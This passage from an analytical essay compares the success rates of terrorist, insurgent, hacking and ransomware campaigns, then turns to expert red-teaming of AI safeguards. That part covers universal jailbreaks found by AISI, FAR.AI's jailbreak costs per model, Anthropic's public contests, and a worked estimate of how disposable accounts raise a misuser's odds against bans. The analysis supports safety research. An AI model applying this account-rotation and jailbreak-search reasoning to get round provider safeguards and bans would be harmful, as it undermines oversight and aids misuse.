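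A government draws up a list like this to deal with groups that still worry it, so a group that had won and disbanded before 2001 was unlikely to be on it. The three victories that Jones and Libicki cite as historical examples, by the Irgun in Israel, EOKA in Cyprus and the National Liberation Front in Algeria, all happened before 1968, when their dataset starts. Both studies therefore miss some of the best-known cases in which terrorism seems to have contributed to success.

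Abrahms also found that groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed to achieve their policy objectives. He argues that the poor success rate is inherent to terrorism, because countries are reluctant to make concessions to groups that mainly attack their civilians. RAND found a similar pattern among insurgencies. Those that used broad terror campaigns tended to lose, while those whose selective attacks spared innocent civilians had a marked advantage.

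Weakness may partly explain these correlations. RAND notes that indiscriminate terror can be a sign of weakness. A group too weak to attack soldiers may attack civilians instead, and then lose because it was weak. Abrahms' sample has only three successes, so it is hard to tell how much the tactic contributed to the failures.

### The dispute over partial concessions

According to Abrahms (2012), opinion among political scientists has shifted twice. Around the turn of the century, Robert Pape and others argued that terrorism often leads to major concessions. In later studies, scholars including Abrahms and Cronin argued that terrorism is politically ineffective.

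Pape's *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003) covers suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2001. Eleven had finished, and in six of them the target government afterward made a significant policy change in the direction the attackers wanted. That is a success rate of 55 percent, nearly eight times the rate that Abrahms found. But the six changes were very unequal, and the rate depends on how small a gain one is willing to accept:

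| What counts as success | Successes out of 11 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers fully achieved a territorial aim | 1 | 9% |
| The target withdrew fully or partly from territory | 4 | 36% |
| As above, or it opened talks on sovereignty | 5 | 45% |
| As above, or it released the group's leader from prison | 6 | 55% |

Under the strictest standard, the only remaining success is the departure of US and French forces from Lebanon, which is also one of Abrahms' three successes. The two scholars' success rates are nearly the same under that standard.

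Pape and Abrahms also divided the fighting into campaigns differently. Only four groups carried out Pape's 11 campaigns. He treated Hamas's attacks on Israel in the 1990s as four campaigns and counted three as successes. Two were followed by partial Israeli withdrawals and the third by the release of Hamas's founder. Abrahms measured Hamas against its larger political objectives and found no success. If attacks with the same purpose count as one campaign, as they do when an actor returns to misuse an AI system after a ban, it is better to judge Hamas as a whole.

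It is also unclear whether the attacks caused Israel's withdrawals, because Israel had already committed itself to withdrawing in the Oslo accords of 1993, before the first Hamas suicide campaign on Pape's list. The attacks may have affected the timing, but Israel was not clearly coerced into carrying out a plan it had already agreed to. If the two partial withdrawals are not counted as successes, Pape's rate falls to 36 percent, even on his generous definition.

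Pape thought that suicide attacks could win limited concessions but would probably not achieve more ambitious goals, so he and Abrahms disagree less than their headline figures suggest. A terrorist group may have a fair chance of winning some concessions but very little chance of achieving its main goals.

For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. To avoid the problem of partial gains, they counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its full stated goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 26 percent of the violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 53 percent of the nonviolent ones.

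The figure for violent campaigns is not far below RAND's 36 percent, and the strict deadline could account for some of the difference. The gap between violent and nonviolent campaigns does not show how the same movements would have done without weapons, because movements may turn to violence where peaceful protest has little chance.

### From campaigns to single plots

All of these rates refer to the fifth level of success, the actor's goal. Terrorists succeed far more often at the fourth level, effect, where an attack counts as a success if it takes place.

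Europol, the European Union's police agency, classifies terrorist attacks as completed, failed or foiled by the authorities. Its 2024 terrorism report lists 120 attacks in 2023, of which 98 (82 percent) were completed, 9 failed and 13 were foiled. The following year's report lists 58 attacks in 2024, of which 34 (59 percent) were completed, 5 failed and 19 were foiled.

Policing may not explain the whole change, because the mix of attackers can greatly affect the overall completion rate even if no group gets better or worse at carrying out attacks. Separatists, mostly on Corsica, carried out 70 of the attacks in 2023, and much of this violence damaged property rather than killing people. Of the 14 jihadist attacks that year, 5 were completed and 9 were foiled, a completion rate of 36 percent. Plots to kill many people tend to take more preparation than setting fire to an empty holiday home,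 which gives the police more time to find them.

These records also omit plots that were abandoned before anyone noticed them, which makes the completion rate too high. The rate becomes too low if the foiled plots include arrests of people who talked about an attack but could never have carried it out.

The table below puts the main results together.

| Unit of counting | Source | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
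|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgency | RAND, 2010 | 73 finished | Clear insurgent win | 36% |
| Insurgency | RAND, 2013 | 59 | Insurgents came out better | 53% |
| Violent campaign | Chenoweth and Stephan | Violent part of 323 | Full stated goal | 26% |
| Suicide campaign | Pape | 11 finished | Any significant concession | 55% |
| Terrorist group | Jones and Libicki | 268 ended | Group achieved its goals | 10% |
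| Terrorist group | Cronin | About 450 | Group achieved its aims | Under 5% |
| Policy objective | Abrahms | 42 | Objective achieved | 7% |
| Attack, EU, 2023 | Europol | 120 | Attack completed | 82% |
| Attack, EU, 2024 | Europol | 58 | Attack completed | 59% |

### Why many attacks can still miss the goal

To reach their goals, most terrorists need a government to give in, and repeated attacks can make that less likely. If one successful attack were enough, a group that completed 59 percent of its attacks would almost certainly win after a few tries.

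An insurgent raid can succeed and still strengthen the opposition. Peru's Shining Path, for example, responded to village self-defense forces with more violence against the peasants, which led more villages to form their own. By 1990, according to an account that RAND quotes, the guerrillas had become trapped in "a kind of trench warfare" against the people they claimed to represent.

Jones and Libicki found that al-Qaeda was involved in more attacks after September 11, 2001, than in its entire earlier history. But these attacks brought it little closer to its goal of replacing several Middle Eastern governments with a single Islamic state, and nearly every government in the world opposed it.

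A defender who counts only battles or defectors can also think it is winning when it is losing. The Vietcong suffered heavy losses in the Tet Offensive of 1968, and the number of reported defectors more than doubled the following year. But American support for the war was collapsing, and RAND dates the start of South Vietnam's decline to the same offensive.

The low success rates of terrorist groups are therefore most relevant to AI misuse campaigns that need other people to change their minds or give in, such as an influence operation meant to alter a government's policy. A fraud ring needs only a victim who sends enough money, so its odds of success may be closer to those of a single attack than a war.

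## How often do hacking and extortion campaigns succeed?

Of the older kinds of attack, computer intrusion is probably the most similar to AI misuse. In both, attackers target a defended service, can probe it from another country, quickly learn whether an attempt worked, and can usually try again easily. But a hacker breaks into the victim's own systems, while someone misusing a chatbot usually wants its help against a third party. Getting into a network therefore corresponds roughly to bypassing an AI model's safeguards, and most of the harm comes after either step.

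Hackers' success rates depend heavily on what they need from the victim. A government trying to change a rival's policy or a criminal gang demanding a ransom needs the victim to comply, but a spy can copy files without the victim's cooperation.

### Hacking to make a government give in

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 episodes of hacking between rival states for their book *Cyber Strategy*. Only 11 of them (5.7 percent) led to an observable concession, according to a passage quoted in Comment Central's review.

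*Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*, by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), describes a dataset in which each entry concerns a "dyad", a pair of rival states. Most catalogues of cyber incidents are curated lists, but this one uses standardized coding procedures. It sorts operations into espionage, which collects information, disruption, which harasses the target, and degradation, which damages the target's systems or capabilities. An operation can work technically without the target conceding.

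The reviewer in Comment Central calls the 5.7 percent figure misleading, and it should be treated with care, at least because spies rarely want a concession. In version 1.5 of the dataset, which covers 2000 to 2016, 148 of the 272 operations (54 percent) were espionage. If the 192 episodes had the same mix, and all 11 concessions followed disruption or degradation operations, about 13 percent of those operations would have succeeded.

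An earlier paper by the same three researchers separates these outcomes. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary, they found that between 2000 and 2014, espionage seemed to achieve its immediate purpose of gathering intelligence, and disruption seemed to achieve its purpose of sending signals through harassment, but neither observably changed the target's behavior in the near term. The few concessions usually followed US operations, often ones that degraded the target's systems.

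The researchers can count only the concessions they can see, and a government that gives in to hackers has strong reason to hide it. They were also arguing for a more moderate view of cyber threats. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) complain that hyperbole based on limited observations had swamped such views. Other scholars, in a discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, noted that a large commercial market also sells information about cyber incidents, but that standardizing its measures would be an immense challenge. For now, the dyadic data is the best available evidence on state coercion, and even the more generous 13 percent is a low success rate, not far from the 7 percent that Abrahms found for terrorist groups' objectives.

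### How often victims pay a ransom

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. Many gangs now steal data as well, or instead, and threaten to publish it. By the time negotiations start, the attack has already succeeded in encrypting files or stealing data, but the gang reaches its goal only if the victim pays.

The longest record of payments comes from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion. The yearly averages below are from Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, and the quarterly figures for 2026 are from the later 2026 edition.

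| Period | Share of victims that paid |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% |
| 2020 | 70% |
| 2021 | 49% |
| 2022 | 41% |
| 2023 | 37% |
| 2024 | 30% |
| 2025 | 24% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 23% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 19% |

The payment rate rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) treats the rise as ordinary variation and states that nearly 80 percent of incidents end without a payment.

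Veeam owns Coveware and sells backup and data-protection products, so it gains when companies prepare to recover without paying. It acknowledges that the figures come from Coveware's own cases and are not a representative sample. Coveware's clients may pay less often than companies that negotiate alone, because its standard advice is to refuse. That could make the reported payment rate too low in every year, but it would not by itself explain a fall of three-quarters since 2019.

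Other companies publish very different rates, and they too have a commercial interest in the subject. Sophos (2026), a security vendor, surveyed organizations that ransomware had hit. Verizon, which sells security services to businesses, combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurance brokers, in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) includes an estimate from Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. The security company SOCRadar reports another Verizon figure, for victims whose names the gangs had published.

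| Compiled by | Victims counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2026 | Those whose data the attackers encrypted | 48% |
| Verizon, 2026 | All ransomware victims in its data | 31% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | All ransomware victims, estimated | 28% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | All extortion cases it handled | 19% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Cases of data theft without encryption | 15% |
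| Verizon, 2026 | Those that gangs named publicly | About 9% |

Much of this disagreement disappears once the rates have the same denominator. Sophos found that attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of attacks. If 48 percent of those victims paid, that is 27 percent of all victims surveyed, which is close to the Verizon and Chainalysis figures. The total would be a little higher if some victims paid only to keep stolen data private.

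The 9 percent figure is also low because Verizon compared payments to known cryptocurrency wallets with the gangs' lists of victims, which leave out many who paid quickly. Gangs publish names largely to put pressure on victims who haven't paid. Some entries may also be false. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026), the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks that gangs claimed in the third quarter of 2026, but victims had confirmed only 247 of them.

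The downward trend in payments is also less certain than Coveware's figures suggest. Sophos found that the share of victims who paid after their data was encrypted was in line with a four-year average of roughly 50 percent. Part of the fall in Coveware's figures may therefore come from a shift toward attacks that copy data without encrypting it, since a company that can still use its computers has less reason to pay.

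Chainalysis reports a much sharper fall than Coveware does. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, Chainalysis estimates that 78.9 percent of victims paid in 2022, 72.2 percent in 2023, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025. Its 2024 estimate was more than twice Coveware's, but their 2025 estimates are close. Claimed attacks rose by 50 percent in 2025. If Chainalysis divides payments by claimed attacks, that rise would have cut its rate from 64 to 43 percent even if the number of paying victims had stayed the same. It is safer to conclude that most victims now refuse to pay than to rely on the exact size of the fall.

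### One gang's five campaigns

The gang Cl0p's record shows how a method's success can change when the same actor keeps using it. In each of five campaigns, Cl0p exploited an unknown flaw in widely used business software, copied data from as many customers as possible and tried to extort each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates the results, and the last column multiplies its estimates together.

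| Software attacked | Year | Organizations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | Over 100 | Close to 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None known |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Not given | Very low | Unknown |

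These figures are rough because Coveware sees only its own cases. Still, the MOVEit campaign's success rate per victim was about a tenth of the Accellion campaign's, though it probably had more paying victims. At least three of the five campaigns made money. The unknown flaw used against Accellion reportedly traded for a few hundred thousand dollars, and the campaign probably earned tens of millions, so Cl0p could profit even if most of its victims refused to pay.

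The Cleo campaign may have failed because the stolen data was not very sensitive. The Oracle campaign also failed, even though the stolen data was often sensitive and victims generally could not work out what Cl0p had taken. Coveware's explanation is that companies have learned from experience that paying does not remove their duty to notify regulators or stop their customers from suing.

Victims have also learned that gangs break their promises. According to Veeam, when police seized the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, investigators found that it had not intentionally deleted any stolen data since 2022, despite repeated payments. In June 2026, a group stole customer data from the software company Klue. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes how a second gang was found to have samples of that data after someone had reportedly paid to have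 it deleted. Each broken promise makes it harder for any gang, not only the one that broke it, to persuade victims to pay.

Refusals to pay have not driven the gangs out of business, though, and a gang can stay in business with a low payment rate if it attacks enough victims. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Check Point counted 2,830 victims on gangs' websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter on record, and 117 active ransomware brands. According to Computing, larger payments roughly offset the lower payment rate in 2025, and total ransomware revenue barely changed.

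### Intruders who want to stay hidden

Spies and data thieves don't need the victim to agree to anything. Once inside, they mainly need time, so how long they stay is a rough measure of their success.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, the part of Google that companies hire to deal with intrusions. In 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Ransomware gangs pull the overall median down because they have to reveal themselves to get paid.

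Victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that an outside organization told them in another 34 percent. The remaining 14 percent probably include many cases in which the attackers revealed the intrusion with a ransom note. Victims who found the intruder themselves took about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. When outsiders told them, the median time to discovery was 25 days, according to a summary on longform.social.

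All these medians leave out intruders nobody has found yet. This matters most for espionage, because the best spies stay hidden longest. Kutscher describes a hidden program called BRICKSTORM that gave intruders access for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they may no longer be able to tell how it began or what the intruder took. Investigators can often establish that a spy had access for months, but not whether the spy found anything useful.

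Software flaws were the most common way in for intruders in both large reports, accounting for 32 percent of Mandiant's cases and 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data. Mandiant's next most common routes were phone calls that trick staff (11 percent) and access that another intruder had already obtained (10 percent), while Verizon's were phishing (16 percent) and stolen credentials (13 percent). Each company sees only the victims who come to it, and narrower sources differ even on the most common route. Deceiving staff by email or phone was the most common route in Coveware's extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026, and Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) lists malicious email among the leading technical causes, at 26 percent.

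Defenders often leave these openings unfixed for weeks. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws already under attack, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Mandiant estimates that attackers begin exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. A persistent intruder can therefore often wait for the next flaw and use it before the target fixes it.

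### The attacks that nobody counts

These reports almost never give the chance that a hacking campaign gets in. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises an information asset, so an attack that the target blocks entirely doesn't count. Mandiant and Coveware start work when a client calls, and companies rarely hire investigators for attacks they have blocked. The published rates therefore describe what happens after an attack has already made some progress.

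Verizon's report covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 (about 71 percent) were breaches, meaning that an unauthorized party definitely obtained data. This share is not a success rate for attacks. It was 96 percent in education and 34 percent in finance, and hackers are surely not almost three times as good at attacking schools as banks. The share depends more on the mix of events than on attackers' skill, because attacks that only overload a website count as incidents but rarely as breaches, and an employee's mistake can be a breach without any attacker.

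In a Sophos survey, 34 percent of organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. According to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026), most large companies in a related survey reported that their firewalls had identified the attack before the gang deployed its ransomware, but about half of those attacks still ended in encryption. The surveys cover only organizations that recognized an attack, so they omit attacks that victims didn't notice.

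It would also be unclear how to count the failures, because software that scans a million addresses for one flaw could count as a million failed attempts, one failed campaign, or no attack yet.

Even without the missing number, we can put an upper limit on how often targets pay. If e is the chance of breaking into a given target and c is the chance that a victim pays after a break-in, the chance that the target ends up paying is e × c, which cannot exceed c. If 20 percent of victims pay, at most 20 percent of targets do, and probably far fewer. The table assumes that c is 20 percent and that a gang independently tries 1,000 targets. The values of e are invented.

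| Chance of entry per target | Chance that a given target pays | Chance that at least one of 1,000 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 18% |

A gang that will rob anyone can succeed with a 1 percent entry rate. Most ransomware gangs seem to work this way. Help Net Security reports that Check Point attributes most of their choices of victim to accessibility and opportunity. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry will almost certainly fail on any given try at that rate, so the spy's overall odds depend on the number of separate tries. Breach reports therefore support the claim that patient, unselective criminals usually get in somewhere, but they don't support any particular estimate for an attacker with a single target.

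Leaving out failed entries makes extortion look more successful than it is. Espionage figures also leave out undetected spies, and there is no reliable way to tell which omission is larger.

AI providers could do better than this. A hosted model receives every request, including those it refuses, so the provider's logs contain failures as well as successes. Linking those failures to campaigns would still be hard.

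### Why a break-in so rarely wins a concession

Attackers break into networks thousands of times a year but seldom get a government to change its policy. Getting a target to concede is a separate stage from breaking in, and a harder one. Suppose 90 percent of a state's operations get in and work as planned, and 6 percent of those persuade the target to concede. The overall success rate is then 5.4 percent. Even if every operation got in and worked as planned, the rate would rise only to 6 percent, because better hacking barely affects the target's decision to concede.

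Ransomware victims give in more often than governments pressured to change policy, probably because they get something definite in return. A company that pays for a decryption key can check that it restores its files. A promise to delete stolen data is harder to check, which is consistent with the lower payment rate for data theft alone. A government that changes its policy has no assurance that the attacks will stop, and it may invite more.

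The success of an espionage campaign doesn't depend on this decision. If spies broke into 90 percent of their targets and found what they wanted in half of those, 45 percent of their operations would succeed, and any improvement in hacking would raise that rate proportionally. Better tools, including AI that can carry out much of an intrusion, should therefore help thieves and spies more than governments trying to coerce their rivals. Extortionists fall in between, since AI can help them threaten more victims without making any one victim more willing to pay.

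## How often do expert testers get past AI safeguards?

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker, usually with the provider's permission, and try to get an AI system to give help that the provider forbids. They know about every attempt they make, so their results, unlike breach reports, include the total number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with about 100 employees. AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested by May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express.

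### The 2026 tests

AISI's most recent safeguard tests include those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent summarizes the results from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added mitigations before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar attacks.

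Earlier in 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. These included tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

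The success rate was 100 percent in both cases, but each was measured on a version that OpenAI later changed. The released models may resist those attacks, but probably not all similar ones, since AISI kept finding new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 from one round to the next.

AISI published a newer result in December 2026, but it measures what the models can do, not how well their safeguards hold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each broke through a simulated company network that had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. AISI ran the test without the usual safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so the result shows what an attacker might gain by getting past them, but not how hard that would be.

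### Ten minutes or seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute's testers had already found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

A success rate of 100 percent doesn't show whether a safeguard is strong or weak, so AISI also measures how long an expert takes to succeed. Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, compares these times in several ways in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

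| Comparison | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is the source of AISI's widely quoted finding that one system took about 40 times more expert effort to break than another. The second row limits how broadly that finding applies. Developers have put extra protection around a narrow set of biological requests, and those protections may not affect someone who wants help with fraud or hacking. AISI also found that models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

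Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The tester used an already public attack on the weaker system in the first row but needed a new one for the stronger system, so the difference in time partly reflects whether a working attack was already available. If someone published the seven-hour attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next person might need only minutes.

A single search is also a poor estimate of the average. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one search that took seven hours is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 2 to about 280 hours (the 95 percent interval). Under the same assumption, the true ratio between the two systems could be anything from just above 1 to more than 1,600. Real search times probably vary less than this, and the other comparisons also show large differences. The evidence supports a large improvement in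 biological safeguards, but not a factor of exactly 40.

Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If a model in 2026 takes as long to break as one did in 2025, its safeguards may well be stronger, because the attackers are better. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such software can reduce the human hours a test takes even if the safeguards haven't changed.

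### Opposite results for the same model

Other testers have found no universal jailbreak in some of the same models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a comparison of four leading models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, all built from publicly documented techniques. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

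| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Skill mattered even with public techniques. The random attacks produced 63 of the universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 of those on Gemini. The expert-guided attacks produced the rest, even though there were only half as many expert-guided attacks as random ones.

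AISI broke the safeguards of GPT-5.6 in every round, while FAR.AI never broke those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the same family. Both results can be right, because AISI tested pre-launch versions and OpenAI then fixed the attacks it reported. FAR.AI also used only known techniques, which a careful developer will have prepared for, and left out more complex and expensive ones. If its attacks had been independent draws, 1,500 failed attacks would put the true success rate per attack below about 0.2 percent, but that figure wouldn't cover new kinds of attack. FAR.AI warns that a model that withstands every attack in its test is not certified secure. The cost estimates are also rough, because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

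According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behavior and leave the model able to do the work. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company put mitigations in place.

OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. One measured part of its search for them on Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time, and OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. There is no good way to convert these figures into the human hours that AISI reports, because one researcher can leave thousands of processors running overnight.

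### One answer or the whole set

A model can refuse nearly every request and still fail a test if the testers make enough requests. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based research group, put 627 requests to each of 134 models, choosing questions that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer, another 51 gave some useful advice, and the other two passed provisionally. If any useful advice counts as a success for the testers, they succeeded against 99 percent of models.

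The testers did far worse when success is counted per request. They got usable responses to between just under 2 percent and 16.9 percent of requests, depending on the test conditions. Even at 2 percent, a model would give about a dozen usable answers to 627 requests, so succeeding at least once against each model is relatively easy. An attacker would still need to know whether those dozen answers included the ones they needed.

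SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the model refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six of these requests still got an answer, though such answers can vary greatly in how dangerous they are. If someone needed five particular answers and had an independent 17 percent chance of getting each, they would get all five about once in 7,000 tries.

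For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about one bad answer than about an actor who gets repeated, tailored help with problems as they arise. A universal jailbreak can provide that help, but testers don't agree on how many questions it must work on to count as universal. FAR.AI sets the threshold at three-quarters, so a jailbreak could count even if it fails on the one step an attacker can't do alone. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 got answers to every question in the set.

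The choice of attacks can change the success rate just as much. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier models. It runs these tests without the classifiers that protect the public product. The table shows the share of prompts that got past the model's own refusals.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, high risk | 94.2% | 2.7% |
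| Biological, severe | 89.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| Hacking | 41.0% | 8.5% |

Sol's figures look very bad because the set consists of attacks designed to work on models like it. Astra's may look too good because nobody designed these attacks for Astra. But OpenAI took half of them from an automated attacker that it had not used in Astra's training, which makes the improvement more credible. Attackers who adapt to Astra will probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

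### Competitions and bounties

Public contests use a crowd of testers instead of a small expert team. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives figures that almost certainly come from a contest AISI ran with Gray Swan. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymized models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4 percent) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. AISI calculated from the same contest that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

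Anthropic has run two contests to test its classifiers, with different outcomes. In the first, described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more permissive version. In February 2025, it opened that version to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

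This time 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 conversations and an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. About 99 percent of participants did not, but the safeguard still failed, because everyone else could have used the universal jailbreak that one participant found. The crowd took 3,700 hours to find it, while AISI took seven hours to find one for a different system. Most of the difference probably comes from the participants, many of whom may have tried for an hour and left, so the crowd's average is a poor guide to what its best member can do.

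In 2025, OpenAI also offered a prize, $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions. A prize alone doesn't give a success rate. An unclaimed prize may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that few capable people thought $25,000 was worth their time. To tell these apart, a company has to publish the number of entrants and the hours they spent, as Anthropic did.

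### How a test differs from a campaign

Expert testers have several advantages over most misusers. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that AISI could examine individual parts of the system. The private organizations that tested Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal.

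Testers also have permission to seek forbidden help, so they don't face the bans OpenAI can impose on other accounts that do so repeatedly. Clymer and colleagues proposed a "ban evaluation" that would account for these bans.

Testers don't always need inside knowledge. GAO's investigators had none of these privileges and still got past the safeguards of all four platforms, but their task was easier than AISI's because they didn't need a universal jailbreak.

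Misusers have advantages of their own. A test may last days or weeks, but misusers can keep trying for months and wait for a new model or a newly published jailbreak. They don't report what works, so the provider may not know there is anything to fix. They can also switch to a model that is easier to break. On FAR.AI's figures, an attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at less than a hundredth of the cost. The public's safety therefore depends on the least protected model that is still good enough for the attacker's purpose. Open-weight models, which Davies' team found about 15 times easier to break, may have even weaker safeguards.

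Misusers can offset some of the risk of bans by using stolen or disposable accounts. If a skilled misuser needs seven hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the provider bans an account after two hours of attacks on average, the race formula gives each account about a 22 percent chance of success. With five accounts that the provider can't link, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72 percent. The two-hour figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the misuser learns nothing from one account to the next. In reality they would learn something, which raises the odds.

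For well-defended biological requests, the expert results probably overstate an ordinary misuser's chances, mainly because experts are more skilled. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack, and a novice who needs 700 hours would have about a 1 percent chance of succeeding with the same five accounts. The results are a better guide to the chances of a skilled group, or of anyone who gets a jailbreak from one. Where experts need only ten minutes, there is much less reason to think a patient amateur would fail.

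### Which level of success the tests measure

Nearly all these tests measure bypass, the second of the five levels. They can't measure access, because the provider usually gives the testers that.

Some tests partly measure assistance. AISI compares the accuracy of the answers with those of an unprotected model, and OpenAI checks whether a jailbroken model can still do the task. FAR.AI doesn't try to judge how useful the output would be to an attacker. Even an accurate answer may not help someone who can't follow it, so researchers need a different kind of experiment to measure whether it does. In one such experiment, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. This is evidence of assistance and uplift,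 but not of an effect, because the participants only wrote protocols.

Testers don't carry out the attack, so the tests don't measure how often attacks take effect or achieve the actor's goal. AISI's simulated networks come closest, but the one that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through had no human defenders. The 100 percent in AISI's record is best read as the chance that a well-equipped expert team gets past a model's safeguards at all. To estimate the chance that a campaign succeeds, an analyst would have to multiply that figure by the chances of passing each later stage, which have to come from real cases.

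## How have disclosed AI misuse campaigns ended?

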